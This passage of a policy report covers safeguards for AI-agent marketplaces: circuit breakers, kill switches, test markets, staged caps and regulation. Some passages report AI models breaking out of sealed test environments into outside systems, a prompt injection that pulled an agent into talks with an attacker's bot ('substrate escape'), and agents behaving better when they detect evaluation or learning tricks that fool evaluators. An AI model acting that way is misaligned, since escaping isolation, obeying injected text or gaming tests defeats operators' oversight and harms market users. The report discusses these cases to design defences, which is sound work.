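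In Europe, each exchange sets its own thresholds and reports them to its regulator, instead of using common ones like the American 7%, 13% and 20%. Draft standards would tell exchanges how to choose their thresholds and what to disclose about them (CMS's *ESMA's Final Reports on Order Execution Policies*). An agent market that covers many kinds of work will probably need the European approach, since no single threshold would suit both translation and computing.

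Regulators are also starting to consider AI traders. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), addressed AI in a February briefing on supervising algorithmic trading. In June, the Bank of England's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, warned that AI agents reacting in unison could make markets more volatile, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*. The bank is now looking at kill switches for trading by AI agents, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns* (2026).

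### How halts have worked in practice

The American market-wide trading halt had its biggest test in March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The S&P 500 fell 7% on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time. The only earlier market-wide halt of this kind was in October 1997 (Moomoo's *What is Circuit Breakers?*). The index never reached the 13% threshold, although it closed 12% down on March 16. A working group set up by the exchanges concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. That conclusion seems reasonable, but central banks were also intervening heavily that month, and nobody can know how prices would have moved without the halts.

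Pauses in individual stocks worked much less well on August 24, 2015. Stocks opened sharply lower that morning, and the price bands set off nearly 1,300 pauses. Most were in exchange-traded funds, which own a basket of stocks and trade like a stock. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket, as they do with index futures. That morning many of the stocks had not opened or were paused, so traders couldn't work out what the baskets were worth or protect themselves by trading the stocks. Some large funds briefly fell by more than 30%, far more than the stocks they owned.

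Agent markets could have the same problem. If an operator pauses trading in computing but not in translation, the translation agent has to quote a price without knowing what its computing will cost. Operators should therefore pause trading in goods that depend on each other at the same time.

China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and dropped it after four trading days. A 5% fall in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On January 4, the first day, the index fell 5%, trading stopped, and the fall reached 7% within ten minutes of the restart. On January 7, the fall reached 7% about two minutes after the restart, and the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule that night.

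### Whether a coming halt makes people sell faster

China's experience looks like a case of the magnet effect, in which a price moves faster toward a threshold because traders expect a halt there. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam modeled this in 1994. A trader who plans to sell in the afternoon but fears a halt at noon will sell in the morning instead. If many traders do the same, they push the price down and cause the halt they feared.

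Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing describe another cause in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. In their model, optimists borrow money to buy shares. They can't sell during a halt, so they have to be sure they could repay their loans whatever happens before trading resumes. As the market nears the threshold for a halt, they sell shares to reduce their debts. The buyers are more pessimistic and pay less, which lowers the price and makes it more volatile. The rule itself therefore makes a halt more likely.

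The evidence for a magnet effect is mixed. In Taiwan, where a stock could move only 7% in a day, Cho, Russell and colleagues found that prices sped up as they approached the upper limit, but found only weak evidence of this near the lower one. Abad and Pascual found no magnet effect in Spain, where a stock that reached its limit went into an auction lasting about five minutes. The working group on March 2020 didn't find a significant effect either. China had other reasons for heavy selling that week, including a weakening currency and the coming end of a ban on sales by large shareholders.

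These results may differ because traders rush when the halt will be long and the threshold is close. In China, only two percentage points separated a short pause from a full day's closure, compared with 13 in the United States. Agents may have a stronger reason to rush than investors because their jobs have deadlines. If the translation agent expects a long pause and owes 50 pages by noon, it should buy its computing now at almost any price. Short pauses that also extend deadlines would remove most of the pressure to rush.

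### A crash that the price bands missed

Wang and Saxena tested several controls on simulated AI traders. They first asked three language models what each would do with 300 shares of a company in various situations, such as after a false headline about an investigation into the company. They then simulated a market in which hundreds of agents followed the models' answers, each making a decision every four minutes.

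The table shows how far the price of a $100 stock fell when the agents followed DeepSeek's answers. In the last column, a large seller unconnected to the agents started the fall, as in the 2010 flash crash.

| Market | False headline | Large outside sale |
|---|---|---|
| No AI agents | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no controls | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| 400 agents, American price bands and pauses | 8.2% | 12.9% |
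| 400 agents, each stopped after losing 3% | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, automatic ten-minute freeze on their orders | 1.1% | 9.2% |

After the headline, the American bands caused no pauses in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents sold over four minutes, so the five-minute average that sets the bands fell along with the price. The freeze worked better because it measured the fall over one minute and compared it with normal movements. A band around a fixed price, such as yesterday's close, would also catch a slow slide. An operator should probably use both a fast measure and a fixed one.

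The loss limit worked because it stopped agents from trading. When Wang and Saxena replaced it with a rule that sold an agent's shares after a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because each sale pushed other agents over their own limits. A kill switch should therefore cancel an agent's offers and leave its holdings alone.

The agents' timing mattered too. When each agent worked on its own cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash after the headline in 13% of runs instead of all of them. But 600 agents still caused one in 97% of runs, so random delays help little once there are enough agents.

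These simulations cover a single, thinly traded stock and omit some of the ways real traders would react. The prompts described prices and positions but not the rules for halts, so the study can't show whether AI agents would rush to sell before a halt.

### What to measure when there is no common price

Translation has no index that could fall by 7%, but an operator can still set a loose price band by comparing each offer with recent prices for similar work. If French product pages usually cost $8 each, the operator could hold any offer above $24 a page until a person confirms it. That would catch a price of $4,000 for 50 pages but not one of $480.

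Market-wide triggers have to measure something other than price. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests watching for sudden increases in how often agents trade, or for one group of agents taking over a resource. The thresholds in the table are starting points that an operator would have to adjust using its own records.

| Trigger | Possible threshold | How soon it shows a problem | Harmless explanation |
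|---|---|---|---|
| Spending rate | Five times the normal amount for that hour | Seconds | A holiday sale |
| Failed deliveries | 10% of the jobs due in the last hour, if 2% is normal | Minutes to hours | One supplier's power cut |
| Dispute rate | Three times the normal rate | Days | One buyer with many similar complaints |
| Length of subcontracting chains | More than four agents on one job | At once | A complicated job |
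| One model's share of trade | Over 40% of purchases of one type | Before anything fails | A good model has become popular |

Only spending and failed deliveries are fast enough signals to justify an automatic pause. Disputes arrive too late to stop a fast failure, so they are better used to decide which sellers to investigate. One model's share of trade measures how vulnerable the market is, and an operator should lower spending limits when that share is high. When a chain of subcontracts gets too long, the operator should block the next subcontract, which doesn't require a pause.

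Tomašev and colleagues propose responding in steps, starting with higher fees or slower access for the agents involved and pausing all nonessential activity only if that fails.

### How many false alarms to accept

A sensitive trigger will often stop a healthy market. Suppose the operator checks a measure every minute and pauses the market when it rises more than three standard deviations above normal. If the measure follows a bell curve, this happens by chance in about one minute out of 740, or about twice a day. With five independent measures, the market would pause almost ten times a day. If the market handles a million trades a day and each pause lasts 15 minutes, each pause would delay about 10,400 trades.

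Requiring two of the five measures to cross their thresholds in the same minute would reduce false alarms to about one every 38 days. Real measures tend to rise together and have more extreme values than a bell curve, so false alarms would be more frequent in practice. Wang and Saxena's freeze, which also used a threshold of three standard deviations, stopped the market 0.6 times per calm hour with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents, because the agents' own trades moved the price. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations reduced these rates to 0.2 and 1.5.

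*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes limiting what agents may do according to how well they score on tests. Setting the thresholds involves a similar choice, because low ones make the system less safe and high ones block useful trade. Operators would have to set them from experience.

False alarms do less damage if the first response is mild. An operator could slow new deals for 15 seconds, as American exchanges do before they pause a stock, and pause the market only if the measure stays high. The operator should also record what caused each alarm, since staff who see ten false alarms a day will soon ignore them.

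### Who can stop an agent

If the fault lies with one firm, a kill switch does less harm than a pause. The kill switch has to work even when the agent ignores messages, so it should cut off the agent's ability to trade. The operator can reject the agent's signatures, and the payment company can refuse to move the agent's money.

In *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, Hemingway (2026) tried four controls on AI agents: a hard stop, a spending ceiling, a pause that a person has to lift, and a breaker for agents stuck in a loop. Hemingway recommends controls that fail closed, meaning the agent stops if the control itself breaks. For example, the translation agent might need a new permission from its operator every ten seconds. If the operator stops issuing them, the agent can make no new deals after ten seconds.

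The drawback is that if the operator's permission server crashes, every agent in the market stops at once. A backup server would help, and so would letting agents finish jobs they have already started.

Stopping an agent doesn't stop the agents it has hired. Linked mandates help, but overseers also need to track all the work an agent has passed on, as Tomašev and colleagues argue.

It should be easier to stop an agent than to restart it. For example, any one of several authorized people could use the kill switch, but two would have to agree to restart the agent. Many firms don't have a kill switch yet. Wang and Saxena cite a survey in which 72% of US banks lacked either kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting the models' failures.

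### What happens to the $400 job during a pause

A pause should normally block new commitments and let existing jobs continue. Suppose the operator pauses the market from 3 p.m. to 5 p.m. on Thursday, when the translation is half finished. If the pause stops all payments, the translation agent can't buy its next $1 block of computing and may lose the work in progress.

| Part of the job | What should happen during the pause |
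|---|---|
| New offers and new subcontractors | Stop |
| Computing already under way | Continues, up to the $60 in the mandate |
| Finished pages | The firm can submit them, and the operator records the time |
| Payment for approved work | Continues, unless the alarm is about fake deliveries |
| Deadlines | Move back by two hours |

If a prompt injection is spreading through delivered files, the operator has to stop deliveries too, even though honest firms will lose work.

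Extending the deadlines takes some preparation. The pages would be due at 2 p.m. on Friday instead of noon, and the escrow would have to expire at 8 p.m. instead of 6. Under ERC-8183, anyone can trigger a refund once a job expires, so if the operator can't change the expiry time in the contract, the retailer could get its $400 back while the evaluator was still reading the pages. Setting the original expiry a day later than necessary would prevent this.

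An operator also can't extend the retailer's mandate, because the retailer signed it with a fixed end time. If the pages are for a sale that starts at noon on Friday, two extra hours may make them useless. The retailer should be able to cancel after a long pause and pay for the finished part.

### When trade moves elsewhere

During a pause, agents can go to another market. In Subrahmanyam's model, if only the main market halts trading, traders move to one with fewer buyers and sellers, and prices there become more volatile. Orders similarly moved to other markets in 2010, when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Procter & Gamble.

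American markets deal with this by stopping together. When the S&P 500 falls by 7%, 13% or 20%, every stock exchange halts. Options exchanges generally halt too, and some stock index futures have price limits at the same levels, according to Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020). Since 2015, the exchanges have also changed their rules so that other exchanges wait for a paused stock's main exchange to reopen it.

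Coordinating agent markets would be harder because they sell different things, some have no operator who could stop them, and one operator's false alarm could close them all. It would be more practical for operators to warn each other automatically about specific dangers, such as a stolen key or a faulty model version. Each could then block the affected firm or model right away and decide for itself whether to pause. A joint halt makes sense only for goods that agents can easily buy on several markets, such as computing, and only if more than one operator has raised an alarm.

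### Agents that cause a pause on purpose

Some market participants can benefit from a pause. A translation firm that promised too much might want its deadlines extended, and a computing supplier might want to block a competitor's sale.

An attacker could trigger a pause very cheaply. Suppose 1,000 jobs of $20 each are due in an hour, 20 of them fail as usual, and the market pauses when more than 10% of jobs fail. An attacker who controls both sides of 89 additional fake $20 jobs could cross the threshold by letting them all fail. At a 2% fee, this would cost $35.60, or nothing if the operator doesn't charge for failed jobs.

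The operator can make this much harder by ignoring jobs between linked accounts and limiting how many failures any one firm can add to the count. If the limit is five, the attacker needs at least 18 firms. A firm that causes a pause should also get no extra time for it.

Tomašev and colleagues recommend hiding the details of monitoring from agents so that they can't game it. Hiding a threshold also makes it harder for agents to rush toward it. But agents can learn a hidden threshold from past pauses, and honest firms need to plan for interruptions. A reasonable compromise is to publish what the operator measures and what happens in a pause, and to vary the exact threshold slightly from day to day. An outside auditor should know the exact thresholds, because an operator that kept them secret from everyone could stop the market whenever that suited it.

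### How to start again

A bad restart can cause the next halt, as China found twice in one week. Agents that were waiting may all send offers in the first second, and many of their old offers will be out of date. The operator could reopen the market as follows:

1. Find out what set off the alarm. A short automatic pause can end by itself if the measure has returned to normal, but a named person should decide when to end a long one.

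2. Block the firm, model or key that caused the problem before anyone else returns.

3. Cancel all offers that nobody has accepted, and make agents check their mandates before they send new ones.

4. Reopen standard goods such as computing with an auction, so that no agent gains by being first.

5. Start with low spending limits, perhaps a tenth of normal for ten minutes, and raise them in steps if the measures stay calm.

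At a tenth of the normal limits, a fault that would usually put $30,000 at risk in 30 seconds can risk only $3,000. But the low limits could block a $400 job while allowing thousands of $1 purchases, so the operator should limit each firm's total spending per minute and exempt jobs that a person has confirmed.

A firm that the operator stopped with a kill switch should face stricter conditions. It should have to explain what went wrong, show that it has fixed every copy of the agent, and start again with small jobs. If the operator stopped the wrong firm, the operator should restore that firm's old limits at once and keep the stop off the firm's record.

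## Test the market and open it in stages

An operator that has chosen its safeguards still has to decide whether they are good enough to let agents spend real money. It controls only some of these safeguards, because others belong to the firms that send agents to the market.

### Who holds each control

Reid and colleagues wrote a framework for Australia's industry department that classifies controls by where they sit and what they do. When several firms' agents trade under common rules, a control can sit with the firm that deploys an agent, in the agreement between member firms, or in the infrastructure they share. Prevention controls stop failures from happening, recovery controls detect failures and limit the damage, and assurance controls check that the other controls work. All of these depend on what the paper calls foundational controls, such as identities and logs.

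| Who holds the control | Prevention | Recovery | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm, for its own agent | A person approves large or irreversible deals | Narrow permissions limit what a hijacked agent can do | The firm attacks its own agent to find weaknesses |
| The agreement between members | Shared definitions of terms such as "delivery" | Dispute rules and a joint plan for data leaks | Compulsory joint tests |
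| The shared infrastructure | A delay between an agent's decision and the trade | Market-wide monitoring and circuit breakers | A test environment open to all members |

The need for shared definitions is easy to overlook. Two agents can exchange a valid message with a "deadline" field but interpret it differently, one as the time by which the firm must submit the pages and the other as the time by which the evaluator must approve them.

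The framework also helps an operator notice when the wrong party is responsible for a control. Firms usually have a reason to prevent failures that would cost them money, but collusion raises sellers' profits, so the operator can't rely on sellers to look for it. Reid and colleagues suggest that the agreement should require every member to monitor its agents for collusion and share the results.

### What must exist on the first day

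Reid and colleagues don't prescribe particular controls, and no regulator seems to have published a minimum list for each kind of agent market. The next table is therefore only a proposal, based on how individual safeguards have worked and failed. Nobody has tested these combinations in whole markets.

A safeguard can wait if people can do its job by hand while the market is small, or if the operator could afford to repay the losses that happen without it.

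| Market | Needed on the first day | Can follow | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed test with play money | Isolation from outside systems, a stop control that agents can't reach, full logs | Escrow, insurance, a tribunal | Nobody can lose money in a trade, so the main danger is that agents get out |
| Capped trade between identified firms | Known principals, signed mandates, liability terms, escrow, spending limits, a kill switch, a person who settles disputes | Ratings, an AI adjudicator, automatic market-wide pauses | The operator knows whom to hold responsible, and people can handle a small number of problems |
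| Open trade in small services | Very low caps for each group of linked accounts, payment confirmed before delivery, rate limits, automatic refunds and pauses | Ratings tied to paid work, deposits, larger jobs | A cheat can return under a new name, and disputes cost more than the purchases |
| Trade in financial assets | Everything that identified firms need, plus any license the law requires, checks on every order, price bands, coordinated pauses, margin, monitoring for manipulation | New products, longer trading hours | Losses can spread through prices within seconds, including to people outside the market |

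For example, if a market handles 100 jobs a day and 2% lead to disputes, one person can settle the day's two disputes in about an hour. The operator can put off adding an AI adjudicator until there are many more disputes. It can also add ratings later, because no agent has a track record when the market opens. But it has to log jobs and payments from the start, since it can't reconstruct them later.

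Some platforms have opened without adequate logs. In *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*, Dey and Viradecha (2026) audited Agentverse, a platform with over 36,000 registered agents, and counted 62 missing capabilities. It kept only recent logs and offered no way to search them, so a retailer that found an error a week after delivery might have no evidence left.

### Why a sealed test can leak

Tomašev and colleagues expect that agents for high-risk sectors may first need a trial in a sealed economy, while those for low-risk sectors may not. But this isolation can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, which led to California's lawsuit. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

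Those tests measured hacking ability, so they gave agents a reason to break into computers. Trading agents have less reason to do so, but a translation agent might still look outside for a dictionary or cheaper computing.

One agent can also lure another out of the market. A seller might send a link and suggest continuing the negotiation on another service, where the market can't enforce its limits or log what happens. Reid and colleagues call this "substrate escape". They describe a demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs, in which a prompt injection led an agent to accept and answer messages from an attacker's bot on Telegram.

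An operator can reduce the risk by letting agents contact only approved addresses. Before any agents enter, testers should take the place of the AI model and try to escape the test environment using only the tools an agent would have. The operator should also assume that the isolation will eventually fail, and keep real payment keys and customers' texts out of the test.

Even if the test market is perfectly sealed, developers can train their agents on whatever worked in it, including tricks that fooled the evaluator. The operator should therefore change the evaluator's checks before opening the real market.

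### Five tests before opening

The pass marks in this table are starting points, which an operator should adjust to the size of its market.

| Test | What the operator does | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated trade | Runs 3,000 varied jobs, some with planted faults such as missing pages | No payment outside a mandate, and the accounts balance to the cent |
| Hostile agents | Pays a team to attack with fake accounts, prompt injections and false complaints | The attacks cost more than they earn, and honest trade falls by less than 10% |
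| Copies of one model | Runs all buyers on one model, then shuts down one computing supplier | No other supplier fails, and prices settle within an hour |
| Loss of a payment provider | Disconnects the main provider for an hour during heavy trade | Nobody pays twice, and no job ends up both paid and refunded |
| Halt drill | Triggers a pause without warning the staff | New deals stop within five seconds, a named person responds within five minutes, and the restart doesn't cause another halt |

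The rarer the fault the operator wants to catch, the more jobs the first test needs. A fault that affects one job in 1,000 has a 95% chance of showing up at least once in 3,000 independent jobs. For the same chance of catching a fault that affects one job in 10,000, the operator would need 30,000. After repairing a fault, the operator has to start counting again. Thousands of near-identical jobs would reveal much less, because they could all miss the same fault.

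The planted faults should include changes to an agent's instructions partway through a task. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company lowers its agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a several-day negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit.

The test with copies of one model checks for the shared failures that financial regulators have warned about. The Mills Review of AI in retail finance, commissioned by the board of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), raised the same concern, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*. The operator should also watch for a cycle that Reid and colleagues describe, in which every buyer's agent switches to the cheapest supplier, the supplier raises its price because of the sudden demand, and all the agents switch again.

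An operator can build its own versions of members' agents for these tests, but it can't imitate agents it can't inspect. Reid and colleagues therefore consider joint tests with the members' real agents more realistic.

Agents may also behave better when they can tell that they are in a test. To check for this, the operator can run the same job several times, varying whether the agent is told that it is under evaluation, that the market is live, or that nobody is monitoring it. If the agent's behavior changes, its good test results are weaker evidence of how it will behave outside tests. Although a single run can prove that an agent is able to cheat, no number of clean runs can rule it out, even if the agent behaves consistently across them.

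Test results also go out of date. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes its tests in a market with a handful of competitors but faces dozens six months later. The operator should repeat the tests before each expansion and after any major change to the models that agents use.

### Caps that rise with results

A market that passes its tests should open only on a small scale at first. British finance has a precedent for this. *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (The Star, 2025) reports that the FCA offers firms a sandbox for experiments with AI and live testing for products that are ready for the market.

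For the translation market, the operator could begin with caps like these:

| Stage | Firms | Largest deal | Unfinished work per firm | Most at risk at once | Needed to move up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | $50 | $500 | $10,000 | 30 days and 3,000 jobs, with no payment outside a mandate |
| 2 | 50 | $400 | $2,000 | $100,000 | 90 days and 10,000 jobs, with unrepaid losses below 0.5% of trade |
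| 3 | 100 | $2,000 | $10,000 | $1 million | A favorable report from an outside auditor |

The $400 job would have to wait for the second stage. The first two stages each require a minimum time as well as a minimum number of jobs, because some problems, such as collusion and hidden translation errors, take weeks to appear. The operator should also pass all five tests again before moving to the next stage.

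The "most at risk" column assumes that every firm fails on the same day, which is possible if they all use the same model. Before each stage, the operator should have enough money or insurance to repay the amount in that column. That would still not cover bad work that buyers have paid for but not yet noticed.

A dishonest firm could behave well in the first stage just to reach the second, where it can take $2,000 at once. Reid and colleagues call this "last-mile betrayal". The operator should therefore raise each firm's deposit along with its cap, and move firms up individually.

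Caps should fall when results get worse. For example, if unrepaid losses rise above 0.5% of trade in the second stage, the market should return to the first stage until the operator finds the cause.

### When to close the market

An operator should publish its conditions for closing before it opens, since it will be more reluctant to close once it is earning fees. It could stop all new deals if any of the following happens:

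1. Money moves without a valid mandate, and the operator can't explain why within an hour.

2. Unrepaid losses in one month use up half the reserve.

3. An agent gets into an outside system that it had no permission to use.

4. The log fails or no longer matches the payments.

If one firm or model turns out to be the cause, the operator can block it and reopen the market to the others. Closing permanently takes more preparation, because someone other than the operator must be able to return the money in escrow, and the records must remain available for as long as anyone could make a claim.

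### Who should supervise the market

The operator sees every trade and can act within seconds, so it has to do the daily supervision. But it profits from the market, and its conflict of interest is much worse if it sells agents itself. With a 2% fee, it earns $8 when another firm's agent wins the $400 job, but $200 when its own translation agent wins. It could help that agent by reading competitors' sealed offers, setting an entry test the agent is sure to pass, or deciding disputes in its favor.

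An operator that sells agents should at least put them in a separate company without access to other sellers' data, and let outsiders run the entry tests and decide disputes involving those agents. Amazon accepted a similar rule on data in 2022, when it made a binding commitment to the European Commission not to use independent sellers' private data in its own retail business.

Ruan (2026) objects that one agent often plans a task, carries it out and judges the result. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* proposes a stricter separation of powers, in which one branch sets the terms in smart contracts, another does the work inside secure hardware, and an independent branch checks the result before anyone can use it. The same principle could apply to a whole market, with different organizations writing the rules, running the trading and hearing disputes.

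However, Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, and the design relies on NetX's blockchain and token. Whoever controlled that system might be able to influence all three branches. Ruan illustrates the design with a hypothetical cross-border payment, so we don't yet have evidence of how it would work in practice.

An industry body could supervise many markets and would have plenty of expertise. EMVCo, which the major card networks own, is already developing a way for companies to share what a consumer has authorized an agent to do (PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026)). But such a body may hesitate to punish the companies that fund it, or write rules that favor them.

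Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark suggested a compromise in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would decide what results it wants and license private regulators to achieve them, and every company would have to hire one of those regulators. Competition would reward regulators for finding cheaper and better methods, but it could also reward leniency, since the companies choose their regulators. The proposal therefore works only if the government checks the results and withdraws licenses from regulators that fail. Clark is a cofounder of Anthropic, which such a system might cover.

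The state is slower and knows less about the technology, but only it can grant some powers. Reid and colleagues point out that no organization can stop a failure spreading across several platforms, and that an operator that triggered a halt might lack legal protection. A law could provide that protection.

In a small translation market, the operator could reasonably enforce the limits, with an independent auditor checking the operator and an outside tribunal hearing appeals. Markets in financial assets also need a public regulator.

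### What regulators were doing in late 2026

Britain's regulators have been especially active, although they have mostly explained how existing law applies. *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026) is a joint statement on personal AI agents from the regulators of competition, finance, data protection and communications. On November 16, DRCF (2026) published a letter to ministers on what the four regulators expect of firms that launch such agents. The letter says firms' engagement with regulators "has not been consistently early or open", as Loosemore (2026) notes in *Latest Agentic Score*.

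The FCA published more specific guidance for financial services on November 24. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that firms remain responsible for AI they buy from suppliers. Firms must also establish whether they are dealing with an agent and what it may do, and consider whether to accept its payments. A company can't avoid needing authorization by calling itself a technology provider.

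The translation market might need authorization, because payment services can require it and the operator holds customers' $400 in escrow. The operator should get legal advice before it opens the market, even though it isn't selling financial products.

It is less clear whether Britain will write new rules. According to Freshfields (2026), the FCA's general position is that it doesn't plan extra regulations for AI, and the Mills Review didn't recommend any. But in October the FCA said it would develop a framework for agents' identity, authority, accountability and execution (PYMNTS, *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance*, 2026), though this might only clarify existing duties.

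American authorities are discussing similar questions. At a September hearing, lawmakers examined AI agents that move money (PYMNTS, *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money*, 2026). In October, Michael Selig, chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, saw a role for computing futures and for rules on AI trading agents (PYMNTS, *CFTC’s Selig Sees Role for Compute Futures, Rules for AI Trading Agents*, 2026). If those futures become common, agents that now only rent computing could start trading in a regulated financial market.

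### Whether to build institutions first

Tomašev and colleagues want people to design agent markets before these markets emerge by accident. UK Finance (2025), which represents British banks and other financial firms, argues that new rules "should not be introduced prematurely", because regulators first need to understand the technology. Its members would have to pay for compliance, but the argument still deserves an answer.

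Building institutions before testing the market risks building the wrong ones. Agents have rarely hired other agents so far, and when Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, few had deliberately connected agents to work together. A designer might spend years on subcontracting rules that nobody needs. The expense also falls hardest on small markets. If an operator spends $500,000 on institutions and earns $8 per translation job, it needs 62,500 jobs to recover the money.

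Waiting also causes harm, much of it to the first users. Reid and colleagues warn that informal habits become hard to change once enough agents follow them. The public registry of agents let almost anyone rate anyone, and setting a stricter rule at the start would have been much easier than cleaning up the fake ratings now.

The two sides disagree less if the operator considers how hard each decision would be to change later. The operator can adjust a fee, a rating formula or a pause threshold in an afternoon, so it can learn what works from actual trading. Changing the format of signed mandates, or linking anonymous accounts to real firms, would require every member to act, so the operator has reason to do more work on such decisions before opening, even when the evidence is thin.

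Starting with low caps lets an operator learn from real trade while limiting losses. Other operators can learn from its failures only if it reports them, and it has little reason to do so. A supervisor could solve this by requiring incident reports before allowing higher caps.
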